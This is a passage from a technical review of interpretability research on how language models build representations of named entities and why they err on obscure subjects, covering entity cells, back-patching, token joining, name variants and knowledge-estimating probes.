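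*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) also warns that the success of adding noise is highly sensitive to the noise level, and that researchers have not used the method much in recent years. Meng and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Yu and colleagues found this too weak to change y much, and they raised it to 1 for the March version. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives tentative evidence that noise can push a layer's inputs outside their normal range and break its usual behavior. In one test, a first-layer attention head seemed to work against the correct answer under noise, but not when the researchers replaced tokens in the prompt instead. Noise is added to the starting vectors, so this problem probably affects the early layers most. Meng and colleagues found the same MLP effect at the subject with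 other types of noise, including noise matched to the distribution of real starting vectors, but they were tracing correct answers, not errors.

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to raise the correct answer in MLP outputs and lower the wrong one in attention outputs. Llama-2 then scored 47.6% on rewordings of questions it had got wrong, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. They trained both stages at once, in layers 20 to 25, so the gain does not show which stage had failed.

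### Entity cells

A more direct test of enrichment is to remove it from a subject the model knows well. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons that give a model access to its knowledge of one entity, and called them entity cells. A neuron here is one row of an MLP's first matrix and the matching column of the second. Most of their results come from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers.

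To find the cell for Donald Trump, they gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activation a of every neuron at the last token of the name. They standardized each activation using its mean μ and standard deviation σ over 399 generic prompts:

z = (a − μ) / σ

They then ranked all neurons in all layers by

score = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

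where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the prompts about Trump. A neuron scores highly if its activation is far from normal and hardly varies with what the prompt asks about him. The top neuron is the candidate cell. According to the paper's list of settings, the researchers used only two prompts per entity, and a standard deviation based on two values can be tiny by chance. They acknowledge that this may make individual results unstable.

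The procedure ranked neurons from all 28 layers for each of 200 popular people, places, organizations and works. For 99% of them, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words.

Yona and colleagues then suppressed the cell by multiplying its activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3, and measured how well the model still recalled facts about the entity. On their scale, 1 is normal recall, and the reference point for lost recall is the log-probability that the model assigns to the same answers when an unknown name replaces the entity's. With the factor at −3 for Barack Obama's cell, recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall for Trump fell only to 0.996. The model could still continue the text fluently. For 131 of the 200 cells, suppression caused a substantial loss of recall for the cell's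 own entity without destabilizing the model.

This comes close to producing an enrichment error on purpose. The prompt still contains Obama's name and the parameters still hold the facts, but the model recalls them little better than it would for an unknown person. The match is imperfect because a factor of −3 reverses the neuron's usual output and triples its strength, whereas an obscure name only leaves something out of the representation. Results at a factor of 0, which would switch the neuron off, would be a better comparison.

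It is also unclear whether every cell stands for an entity. In the full list, Troy and Helen of Troy have the same cell, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers read the activations at the end of the name, so these cells may respond more to the last word than to the whole name. However, some entities keep the same cell when their names are spelled differently.

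### Restoring a subject through one neuron

Yona and colleagues also tried the reverse, activating a cell when the name was absent. They replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to an average over entities. Then they set the chosen neuron to

m + α(v − m)

where m is its average value, v is its value for the target entity, and α is a strength between 1 and 200. They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions.

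With the name in place, the model met this standard on 109 of 262 questions. On those 109, activating the correct cell succeeded 63.3% of the time, while using the average vector alone or activating another entity's cell each succeeded 1.8% of the time. One neuron was nearly always as good as five. Of 79 entities, 41 passed with one neuron and 42 with five.

The gap is large enough to be convincing for some entities, but 63.3% is probably too high an estimate of how often one neuron is enough. Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths for each entity and reported the best, and a strength of 200 takes a neuron far outside its normal range. They also tested only entities that had already passed the suppression test. As they point out, a fixed strength would make the result easier to interpret.

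A neuron that responds to Obama's name seems to work like an index entry that leads later layers to the stored facts, since one neuron cannot contain everything a model knows about him. If so, a subject's representation could lack detail either because no such neuron responds to the name, or because one does but the later layers have stored little about the subject. Suppressing the neuron imitates only the first case.

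Far fewer cells passed in other model families. The table uses a somewhat different injection test, which allows up to five neurons. It requires the correct answer to reach at least 30% of the probability it has when the name is present, and to beat both controls.

| Model | Passed suppression test, of 200 | Also passed injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
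| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo-7B, suppressing the Obama cell also reduced recall for Trump, so the loss was less specific to Obama. The weak result for Llama-3.1-8B fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that recalling a fact in that model usually took several layers. Single-neuron access may be peculiar to some Qwen models.

Even in Qwen2.5-7B, single neurons cannot represent every subject the model knows. Each layer has about 19,000 neurons, so layers 0 to 5 have about 114,000, far fewer than the number of subjects with Wikipedia articles. The model has to represent most subjects through combinations of neurons. Yona and colleagues ranked neurons one at a time, which could easily miss these combinations, and they tested no obscure subjects.

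### Facts that arrive too late

Enrichment also has to happen before the attention heads read from the subject. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested how late it can happen by swapping subject vectors between prompts. For example, Agarwal replaced the vector at "France" in a question about France's capital with the vector at "Japan" from the same question about Japan. In early and middle layers, such swaps changed the answer to the one for the new subject, here Tokyo, in 90–100% of cases. In late layers, the rate fell to 2–4%. The drop came around layers 18 to 20 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and around layer 32 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B.

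In the earliest layers, such a swap is nearly the same as retyping the word, so success there is unsurprising. The layer at which the swap stops working is more informative, because it shows when the model uses a good representation. The experiment doesn't show what happens with a poor one, because all the items were familiar, such as capitals and plurals.

A model can fail a two-step question even when it knows both facts, because it may finish the first step too late. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it has to work out that the performer is John Lennon, then recall his wife in the remaining layers, which may not store that fact. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested this idea with a method they call back-patching. They ran the prompt once and saved a vector from a later layer. Then they ran it again, put that vector into an earlier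 layer at the same position, and let the model continue. This lets the early layers process the question again with Lennon already identified.

The experiment used 202 to 595 questions per model that the model got wrong despite answering each step correctly when asked separately. The table shows how many of these back-patching could correct when applied at the end of the first step ("Imagine") or at the end of the question. The last two columns give the average layer where the intermediate entity, here Lennon, first became readable at "Imagine".

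| Model | Corrected at first step | Corrected at end of question | Layer, correct answers | Layer, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41% | 42% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32% | 36% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 47% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57% | 58% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The best result, 66%, is the main evidence that a model can identify a subject too late to use the facts it has stored about it. But Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any combination of source and target layer produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such combinations. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of succeeding by luck, 63% of the questions would be corrected. Neighboring layers give similar results, so luck must contribute less than this, but the researchers report no comparison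 with random patches. The timings also do not fully fit the explanation. In Pythia 6.9B, where back-patching worked best, the intermediate entity appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes.

*Racing Thoughts* (2024) used back-patching on questions about ambiguous words with Google's Gemma-2. Accuracy rose by more than 30% when the researchers searched for the best pair of layers for each question, but no single pair achieved this across all questions. Patching late vectors into the first layers regularly made the model worse.

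In the LLaMA models, back-patching worked slightly better at the end of the question than at the first step, so part of the failure may have nothing to do with the subject. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes a clear example. The researchers taught Pythia-410M the capitals of countries as plain statements, and the model then failed completely when they asked for the same facts in the form of a list. Patching the vector at the country's name didn't help at any layer they tried. Patching the final position fixed most of the failures, even with a vector from "The weather today is", which mentions no country, so the model's representation of the country was already good enough.

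Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, explain back-patching differently. They argue that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention heads select from them, so models do not work through the steps in strict order. On four-step questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer became readable at the last token around layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate entity became readable at the subject (layer 5.6). On this view, back-patching helps because it strengthens early recall that was too weak in the context of a longer question. When a model failed such a question despite knowing each individual fact, Liu and colleagues found less of the later steps' knowledge in the early layers. When it also failed some of the individual facts, even the entity from the first step was hard to find. These last failures are the closest to weak enrichment, but the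 evidence here comes from reading vectors, not changing them.

### Supplying the missing outputs

The experiment that comes nearest to repairing weak enrichment uses vision-language models, many of which consist of a language model with an image encoder attached. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, found that 11 of 14 such models answered factual questions about a pictured entity less accurately than their underlying language models did when given the entity's name. They counted only pictures in which the model had correctly identified the entity. LLaVA-MORE-8B, for example, scored 23%, against 41% for its underlying language model. In the models with the largest losses, the entity became recognizable only in the middle to late layers, after the early MLPs that would normally add facts about it.

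For each of three LLaVA models, the researchers took 100 questions that the model got wrong but the text model it was built on got right. They saved the text model's early MLP outputs at the entity's name and patched them into the LLaVA model. This corrected an average of 35% of the answers. Patching the same outputs into random positions corrected 16%, and back-patching corrected 13%.

This design avoids the main problem with noise, because the patched vectors come from a run in which the model had the right information. The result supports the idea that missing early MLP outputs can cause wrong answers. But the advantage over random positions is only 19 percentage points, and some of it may come from how Venhoff and colleagues chose the position. They picked the position where a gradient estimate predicted the largest shift towards the text model's answer, which was correct for these questions.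 Random patching also did better than back-patching, whose original results had no random control.

### Obscure subjects

An obscure name in text is a harder case than a picture of a familiar glacier. The LLaVA models' text counterparts could already answer the questions, Yona and colleagues chose popular entities, and Biran and colleagues kept only questions for which the model could recall each fact separately. Yu and colleagues studied natural errors, including some about obscure subjects, but they altered the names with noise and supplied no facts. None of these experiments tested whether adding the missing attributes to an obscure subject's representation corrects a natural error.

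Experiments that damage a good representation can't substitute for experiments that repair a weak one, because damage is easier than repair. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) compared correct and wrong runs of the same prompts and swapped vectors between them at the first step of generation, not at the subject. Vectors from correct runs fixed at most 33.3% of the wrong runs, compared with 12.5% for random patches, while vectors from wrong runs spoiled up to 87.5% of the correct ones. Many kinds of interference can stop a model from correctly naming Obama's wife, so such failures are weak evidence about why models make errors on names that were rare in their training data.

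For many obscure subjects, the model may have no correct vector to copy. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) attributes errors on rarely mentioned subjects to missing knowledge, partly because the three models it tested for this rarely contained the correct answer. A repair would then need vectors from elsewhere, such as a copy of the model further trained on a few sentences about Asprey. If that copy's early MLP outputs at "Asprey" made the original model answer "London", and its outputs for a jeweller in another city did not, researchers could attribute the error to weak enrichment with far more confidence than experiments that add noise allow.

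## How the pieces of a name become one entity, and how this can fail

An obscure name can end up with a thin representation in two ways. The model may never join the name's tokens into one entity, or it may join them but have little stored about that entity. In both cases, the attention heads in later layers have no correct fact to copy. Another spelling of the name might recover the fact if the tokens were never joined, but it can't if the model never learned the fact.

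The name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea reaches GPT-2 as the tokens Piet, ro, Men and nea. In the first few layers, attention heads at "nea" copy in information about the three earlier tokens, so the vector there holds traces of all four, but still as separate pieces. MLP layers then have to respond to this particular combination and add what the model has stored about him, such as that he was Italian and ran the 200 metres.

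### Athletes' names in Pythia 2.8B

The most thorough attempt to explain this step is *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts by the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The team tried to find out how Pythia 2.8B does one narrow task, getting from an athlete's name to their sport. It used prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

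In outline, for two-token names, attention in layers 0 and 1 adds the first name's starting vector to the vector at the surname. MLP layers 2 to 6 process the sum, and after layer 6 a linear classifier can identify the athlete's sport. The team could remove MLP layer 1 and all attention from layer 2 onwards with little damage. The remaining five MLP layers still gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

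These layers have to do more than pass the sum along. Suppose that a name's score for basketball were just a contribution from the first name plus a contribution from the surname. Whatever the contributions, it would then be true that

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Keith Smith) = score(Michael Smith) + score(Keith Jordan)

and the model could not raise the score for Michael Jordan without also raising it for other Michaels or other Jordans. To recognize one person, the MLPs have to break this equality by responding to the two names together more strongly than their separate effects would predict.

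The team measured this response by comparing each neuron's activation for Michael Jordan with its activation for names that share only the first name or only the surname. The input to the neurons that write the sport already depended on the combination of the two names, before those neurons applied their own nonlinear function. Neurons in earlier layers must therefore have done part of the combining.

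Under a second account, which the team called hash and lookup, the first MLPs give each name an arbitrary code, nearly unrelated to the codes of other names, and later MLPs look up the sport that belongs to the code. If so, a classifier trained to predict the sport from layers before the lookup should do no better than chance on athletes it had not seen. Its accuracy on these athletes instead rose steadily through layers 2 to 4. The team rejected the strict version of the idea and could neither prove nor refute a looser one.

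After six or seven person-months, the researchers largely gave up on explaining the lookup. They attribute this more to the task than to their tools. Knowing that George Brett played baseball doesn't help predict Tim Duncan's sport, so the model has to memorize each athlete separately instead of learning a general rule. Very many parameter settings that are hard to interpret would store the same table equally well, and there is no reason to expect training to arrive at one that a person can read. The researchers also tried small models trained only on arbitrary pairs, but these were no easier to interpret. They acknowledge as a weakness that five layers of about 10,000 neurons each can hold far more than 1,500 facts, so the task left the role of most neurons undetermined.

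The failure of hash and lookup makes it harder to distinguish a name whose tokens were never joined from one with no facts stored under it. If the model first joined the tokens into a code and then looked up facts under that code, a researcher could check each step separately. In Pythia 2.8B, however, the same few MLP layers seem to do both at once. Fetching the previous token probably works for any name, famous or not. If no neurons then respond to the pair of tokens, failing to join them and having nothing stored are the same event. The two failures differ only when the model does hold the facts and reaches them through another form of the name.

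A model can also guess an athlete's sport without joining the pieces of the name. The team predicted the sport better than chance from the starting vectors alone, probably because some surnames belong mainly to one famous player and because names hint at where people come from. Two people may also share a name, as the basketball player Michael Jordan and the computer scientist Michael Jordan do. The researchers guess that a model either ignores the less famous person or stores a blend of the two, but they did not test this.

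### What disappears from the last token

If an entity takes the place of the pieces, the pieces should become harder to find. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property from an internal vector. Each probe used the vector at one position to predict the current token, the next token or one of the three previous tokens. They trained a separate probe for each layer and target position on 428,000 tokens of general text, then applied the probes to CounterFact subjects in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b.

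At the last token of a subject, the probes' accuracy at identifying the current token and those before it dropped rapidly. In "Star Wars", for example, "Star" and "Wars" soon become hard to read from the vector at "Wars". This drop did not occur at "Star" or at tokens outside the subject. It did occur at the last piece of ordinary words that the tokenizer splits, in a test of 80,606 such words from Wikipedia. Llama-2's tokenizer, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

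Feucht and colleagues turned the pattern into a score for how far a model treats a run of n tokens, from position p to position q, as one unit:

score = [δ(q, 0) + Σ s(t, i) · δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

The sum runs over every position t in the run and over i = −1 and −2, the two tokens before t. δ(t, i) is the drop from layer 1 to layer 9 in the probe's probability for the correct token at position t + i. The sign s is +1 if that token is inside the run and −1 if it is outside. For the four tokens of Pietro Mennea, the formula has nine terms. Six count in favor of treating the name as a unit, such as the forgetting of "Men" at "nea". The other three count against it because they measure the forgetting of words before the name.

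The score is a weak detector of multi-token words and names. The researchers used it to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into units and kept those that occurred more than once. For Llama-2, this gave about 1,800 sequences. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but they covered fewer than 2% of all such words in the articles. For Llama-3, only 5% of about 900 sequences were multi-token words or names. In a passage about Thelonious Monk, "dramatic" and "twists" scored highest, and the unit containing the pianist's surname included a stray apostrophe. Because the score misses so many words, a low score for an obscure name would not show that the model had failed to join its tokens.

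When a probe fails, the information may still be in the vector, in a form that a linear probe trained on general text does not pick up. A more important limitation for explaining errors is that Feucht and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2 and 5,495 for Llama-3. They say that names of people who are not famous, and of plausible fictional towns, remain an open question. Tuomi found fragments such as "Vog" for invented people, which is what one would expect if the pieces of a name persist when no entity replaces them, but Tuomi took those readings at the end of the prompt rather than at the name.

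### Reading the entity layer by layer

Patching can also show how a model represents a name at a given layer. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) takes an internal vector from one prompt and inserts it into a second prompt designed to make the model describe it. The second prompt contains three examples of the form "name: short description" and ends with a placeholder. The inserted vector replaces the one at the placeholder, and the model writes the fourth description. Unlike vocabulary projection, this works in early layers, and it produces a phrase rather than a ranking of tokens.

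Their main example is "Diana, Princess of Wales". Google PAIR, a research group at Google, explains that to answer a question about her date of birth, a model has to resolve the name to the princess rather than the Roman goddess or the first name in general. In Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on LLaMA, the vector at the last word, "Wales", produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom at layers 1 and 2, and of a country in Europe at layer 3. The description was of a title for queens at layer 4 and of the title given to the Prince of Wales's wife at layer 5. The model first described Diana herself at layer 6, with her dates and her marriage to Charles. For "Alexander the Great", it described Great Britain and the Great Depression before it described the king.

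The model seems to work backwards from the end of the name, taking in more distant tokens layer by layer. At layer 4 or 5, the vector represents more than a single token but not yet the right entity. If the process stopped there, the model could give a wrong answer. For example, if it had taken in only "Princess of Wales", it would retrieve many facts, but some would be about the wrong woman.

But the description at layer 6 does not prove that Diana's dates were already in the vector, because the layers after the patch can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out. The method shows that the vector contains enough for those layers to identify Diana. It is therefore a good test of whether the pieces of her name have been joined, but it does not reliably measure how many facts the early layers have added.

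The researchers took the 200 most popular and the 200 least popular subjects in PopQA, a dataset of questions about entities, and measured how much the wording of the descriptions overlapped with Wikipedia's. The overlap increased over roughly the first five layers and then slowly fell, perhaps because traces of the placeholder interfere when the patch comes late. Descriptions of the least popular subjects were significantly worse. This is one of the few measurements of joining on obscure subjects, but it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of failure. A poor description could mean that the vector does not identify the subject, or that it does but the model has no information about the subject.

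They also moved vectors from Vicuna 7B into the 13B model through a learned mapping, and the descriptions generally improved for both popular and rare subjects. A larger model can name a rare subject correctly only if the smaller model's vector identifies it. So for at least some rare subjects, the 7B model may have joined the pieces of the name well enough but lacked the facts. This inference is shaky because the 13B model may simply write descriptions that look more like Wikipedia's. In the Pythia family, the smaller model gave the better descriptions, and patching into the larger one helped less.

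### Words that never come together

The same technique can test whether a joined word still holds its spelling. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Tokens to Words* that models have an inner lexicon, a store of words and names beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary. Their experiments use words more than names, but they come closest to observing the joining process as it fails.

They first tested whether Llama2-7B distinguishes words from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping each one at a position where it normally occurs, so that "ing" still came last. A classifier that compared each vector with its four nearest neighbors reached 89% accuracy in telling words from nonwords at the last token by layer 13, but only 61% at the second-to-last token. The difference therefore arises when the word is complete, and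 does not just reflect which tokens often occur together.

Next they split words that normally have their own token (for example, "cats" into "ca" and "ts") and checked whether the vector at the last piece resembled the starting vector of the whole word. It did in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words. When a typo caused the split, the share was 66%. Words that the tokenizer always splits have no whole-word vector for comparison, so the researchers patched the last token's vector into a prompt where the model has to repeat a word. With vectors from the best layers, 5 to 7, the model produced the right word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with the vectors from every layer.

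Those words are the obvious candidates for failed joining. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that they may be missing from the inner lexicon. Alternatively, the model may have joined them in a form this prompt does not bring out, or represented them correctly but misspelled them, which would count as a failure because success required every token of the original. The researchers asked no questions about these words, so the 22.6% is not yet evidence about wrong answers.

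The way tokens are joined into words is consistent with what Google DeepMind found for athletes. Among 5,571 two-token words, the last token attended strongly to the first in layers 2 and 3, more than a single-token word attends to its predecessor, and this attention then fell by up to about 90%. MLP outputs began to match the whole word a few layers before the full vector did. For words split before the ending "ing", "ion" or "est", these matching MLP outputs occurred in about 5% of layers. Cancelling them reduced the share of words successfully recovered from 85% to 18%, while cancelling an equal number of outputs at random had almost no effect.

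They then tried the same intervention on factual recall, using the prompt "The capital of [country] is" with countries whose names are a single token.

| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name left whole | 95% |
| Name split into two tokens | 88% |
| Split, random MLP outputs cancelled | 74% |
| Split, outputs matching the country's name cancelled | 41% |

Splitting the name lowers accuracy by only 7 points, because the model rejoins the pieces. Blocking this rejoining dropped accuracy to 33 points below the random control. This is the best evidence that a model will answer questions about an entity wrongly if it fails to join the pieces of the entity's name.

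This result is harder to interpret than it looks, because an MLP output that matches "France" may well also add facts about France. If joining and storage share layers, as they seem to in Pythia 2.8B, then part of the drop comes from lost enrichment. The countries are also among the best-known subjects, and the researchers caused the failure themselves.

The joined vector is at least usable as a single unit. Kaplan and colleagues added the joined vectors of multi-token words to Llama2-7B's vocabulary and briefly trained only the new entries. The model then read and wrote text with them almost as accurately as before. On one set of Wikipedia articles, it predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% for the original model.

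### Splitting a question in unusual ways

In the capitals experiment, only the country's name was split in an unusual way. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, split the whole input in unusual ways. A tokenizer always splits the same word the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows many other splits, down to single characters. The researchers gave three instruction-tuned models questions whose usual tokens were randomly split into smaller ones, and questions split into single characters. The models had not been trained on either kind of split.

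WikidataQA is a set of short factual questions. With the normal tokens, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 81.2% of them correctly, Llama-3.1-8B 78.6% and OLMo-2-7B 73.2%. The table gives the loss in percentage points under random splits and then under single characters. It also includes TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, and two tasks that depend much less on recalling facts about a subject: GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and DROP, a set of questions about passages supplied with them.

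| Task | Qwen | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikidataQA | 7.6 / 9.0 | 12.4 / 18.0 | 28.8 / 32.2 |
| TriviaQA | 1.0 / 3.8 | 9.8 / 13.6 | 22.2 / 34.8 |
| GSM8K | 6.1 / 8.5 | 11.7 / 16.0 | 23.1 / 35.8 |
| DROP | 0.8 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 5.0 | 5.6 / 7.6 |

Qwen loses about a ninth of its WikidataQA score when it has to read character by character, and OLMo loses 44%. Each model loses nearly the same amount on arithmetic, which doesn't require identifying an entity, so most of the loss probably comes from reading unfamiliar input in general rather than from failing to join names. Scores on DROP fall far less, which may be because a supplied passage offers many chances to recover the meaning.

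Zheng and colleagues also found that this robustness depends on instruction tuning. When the input was split into characters, models that had only been pretrained produced misspelled and barely grammatical text, even when their output made it clear that they had understood the topic. The researchers suggest that both kinds of model understand the input but take it to be full of spelling mistakes, which a pretrained model then imitates. A wrong answer under an unusual split can therefore come from the way the model writes rather than from a failure to recognize the subject, and the losses in the table can't be used to tell which.

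Instead of changing the tokens, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, asked whether models do worse on questions whose words the tokenizer already splits badly. They gave each split word a penalty. The version that predicted errors best was

penalty(w) = (weight / k) · Σ [1 − P(tᵢ | preceding text)]

where the word w consists of k tokens t₁ to tₖ, and P is the probability that the model itself gave to each of them. Common nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs have a weight of 2, and other words, including names, a weight of 1.

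On a set of geography questions, penalties were higher for the questions that Phi, Mistral and Qwen got wrong than for those they got right (p < 0.001 for each model). Llama showed no clear effect (p = 0.078 at best for this penalty), and the questions it got right actually contained more split words than those it got wrong. Across seven kinds of task and four models, the best versions of the penalty were significant at the 5% level in 17 of 28 combinations.

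However, the penalty measures familiarity as well as splitting. A model that knows of Pietro Mennea will give "nea" a high probability after "Pietro Men", so the penalty for his name is low. If the model doesn't know of a Pietro whose surname is equally fragmented, it will give the tokens of that surname low probabilities, which makes the penalty high. An obscure name would therefore get a high penalty and a wrong answer even if how the tokenizer split it made no difference. Pawar and colleagues claim only a correlation, and they describe bad tokenization as one weak cause of errors among many.

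### The same entity under another name

If a model answers a question correctly under one name for the subject and wrongly under another, it has the fact, but the second name did not lead to it. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda et al., 2026) introduces RedirectQA, a dataset of 15,888 pairs of questions that differ only in the subject's name and have the same correct answer. The names come from Wikipedia's redirects, the pages that send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on The New York Times. The paper tests 13 models, from Pythia-410M to GPT-4o-mini.

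In their examples, Pythia-12B identified David Guetta as a DJ but identified him as an actor when given his pseudonym, Jack Back. It also correctly identified Stan Coveleski as a baseball player, but called him an actor when his name was spelled "Stan Covaleski". Sometimes the less official name worked better. The model gave José García Castro's sport as baseball, but correctly answered soccer when given his nickname, Pepillo II.

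This was common in a preliminary test with PopQA questions, where Pythia-12B was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. The published counts imply that it answered 7,106 questions correctly under the title of the Wikipedia article, but got 2,821 of those, about 40%, wrong under the other name. Another 608 were right only under the other name. Some of these changes must be luck, because a model that guesses "actor" for every unfamiliar name will sometimes be right, and a model may guess soccer from a Spanish nickname without having learned anything about the player. Even so, 40% is a large loss for facts that the model could produce under the article's title.

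In the main dataset, all the models changed some of their answers, though larger ones in the same family tended to be more consistent. Differences in punctuation, capitals or accents did the least harm, followed by misspellings and other common errors. Pseudonyms, other alternative names and abbreviations did the most, and initialisms were especially hard. This order fits the idea that models can repair a damaged string fairly well. "Jack Back", a pseudonym of David Guetta, has no errors to repair. The model may easily join its two tokens into a person it has no information about, without retrieving any of the facts it has stored about Guetta.

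For the models whose training data are public, Nishida and colleagues then counted how often each name appears in the training text and how often each entity appears under any of its names. They used partial correlations, which measure how two quantities vary together after removing the influence of a third. For Wikipedia titles in Pythia-12B, accuracy had a partial correlation of 0.148 with the frequency of the entity and −0.009 with the frequency of the title itself. For alternative names, the figures were 0.146 and 0.064. These correlations are all small, but text that uses an entity's other names does seem to help, which should not happen if a model stored facts separately under each name.

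When asked directly whether two names belong to the same entity, Pythia-12B did barely better than chance, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs) of 52.2%. It recognized only a third of the true matches. So a model may share facts between two names without being able to say that they refer to the same entity. The researchers did not examine internal states, so their results do not show at which layer the model's representations of "Jack Back" and "David Guetta" diverge.

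Yona and colleagues repeated their search for entity cells with a few names written in different ways. In Qwen2.5-7B, most misspellings and rewordings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron in layer 2. The search also found one neuron for the FBI under both its initials and its full name, and one for Paris across several languages and scripts. This is good evidence that, at least for these three entities, the model can respond by layer 2 to the entity rather than to a particular string.

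The pattern is much weaker outside the Qwen family. The search returned exactly the same neuron in 30% of trials in OLMo-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B, 40% in Mistral-7B and 50% in Llama-3.1-8B. Stable neurons also aren't necessarily important. Llama-3.1-8B had the most stable results of these four models but tied with Mistral-7B for the fewest cells that passed the injection test. Models without stable single neurons may still recognize a respelled name through several neurons together.

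### From famous names to obscure ones

None of these studies measures how completely a model joins the pieces of a name on questions it naturally gets wrong. Kaplan and colleagues produced wrong answers by cancelling parts of the model, while Nishida and colleagues recorded natural errors but did not look at internal vectors. Ghandeharioun and colleagues examined the vectors of rare subjects but did not compare right and wrong answers. Taken together, these results make it reasonable to infer that incomplete joining causes some errors about obscure subjects, but so far this is only an inference.

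A model that recognizes variants of famous names may still fail on misspellings of obscure ones. People have misspelled, abbreviated and translated Barack Obama's name many times, and much of that text has probably ended up in training data. A model that treats "Barak Obama" as the president may therefore have learned the misspelling as another name for him. "FBI" is an especially easy case because the abbreviation is at least as familiar as the words it stands for. A misspelled obscure name may appear nowhere in the training text, in which case the model has to work out the intended name without having seen that misspelling before.

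Famous names also carry more information than a model needs to identify the entity. Feucht and colleagues note that after "The E" and "iff", a model may already be able to predict "Eiffel Tower", before reading "el" or "Tower". "Barack" is nearly enough to identify Obama. The model can therefore still identify the right entity if attention brings over only some of the pieces. Brenda Johnston, the little-known woman in the study by Cheang and colleagues, shares her first name with thousands of people and her surname with thousands of others, so a model that loses either one can't distinguish her from them.

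The choice of test words widens the gap. Kaplan and colleagues split words and country names that normally have their own tokens, which tokenizers give to frequent strings. The model had a whole-word vector for each of them and had seen it many times in training. It has no such vector for Mennea, only what its MLP layers learned from seeing those four tokens in a row. Rare names tend to be split into more tokens and, also because they are rare, to have fewer facts stored about them. Comparing famous names with obscure ones therefore cannot show which of the two causes the errors. Separating them would require equally rare names that the tokenizer splits into different numbers of tokens.

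## Probes that link thin representations to obscure subjects

Most of the evidence so far comes from famous subjects or from small sets of chosen names. Probes need only one run of the model per name, so they can cover thousands of subjects, including obscure ones. If obscure subjects tend to have thin representations, a probe should be able to use the vector at the end of a subject's name to estimate how many questions about that subject the model will answer correctly.

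To train such a probe, a researcher runs the model on text containing the subject's name, saves the vector at the last-subject position, and pairs it with a label, such as the model's accuracy on questions about that subject. The researcher then fits a simple formula that predicts the label from the vector and tests it on other subjects. This does not change the language model. The probe can make its prediction before the model generates any of its answer.

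A successful probe shows that the vector contains information that correlates with the label, but it doesn't identify that information. If a model answers questions about basketball players better than questions about villages, a probe that only distinguished people from places would predict accuracy fairly well. A probe could also rely on token count, since rare names tend to have more tokens, or on whether the model recognizes the name, which it may have seen often without learning anything about the subject. To show that a probe detects stored facts, a study has to hold these properties constant or measure how well they predict the label on their own.

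### Estimating knowledge from a name

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, built a probe called KEEN. They took 3,472 subjects from PopQA and generated an average of 5.3 questions about each. They then gave six models, from GPT-2 XL to the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, the neutral prompt "This document describes" followed by the name. From three neighboring layers, about three quarters of the way through each model, they took the vectors at the last-subject position, rescaled every entry to between 0 and 1, and averaged the three into one vector z. The predicted accuracy is

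score = σ(θ · z)

where θ holds one weight per entry of z, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the weights that minimize the squared difference between the score and the model's real accuracy on the subject.

On subjects outside the training set, the score correlated with accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model. Even the highest correlation accounts for a little less than half of the variation in accuracy. But no probe could reach a correlation of 1, because five questions per subject give only a rough estimate of accuracy. For a subject with a true accuracy of 35%, about the average for Pythia 12B, the standard error is about 21 percentage points.

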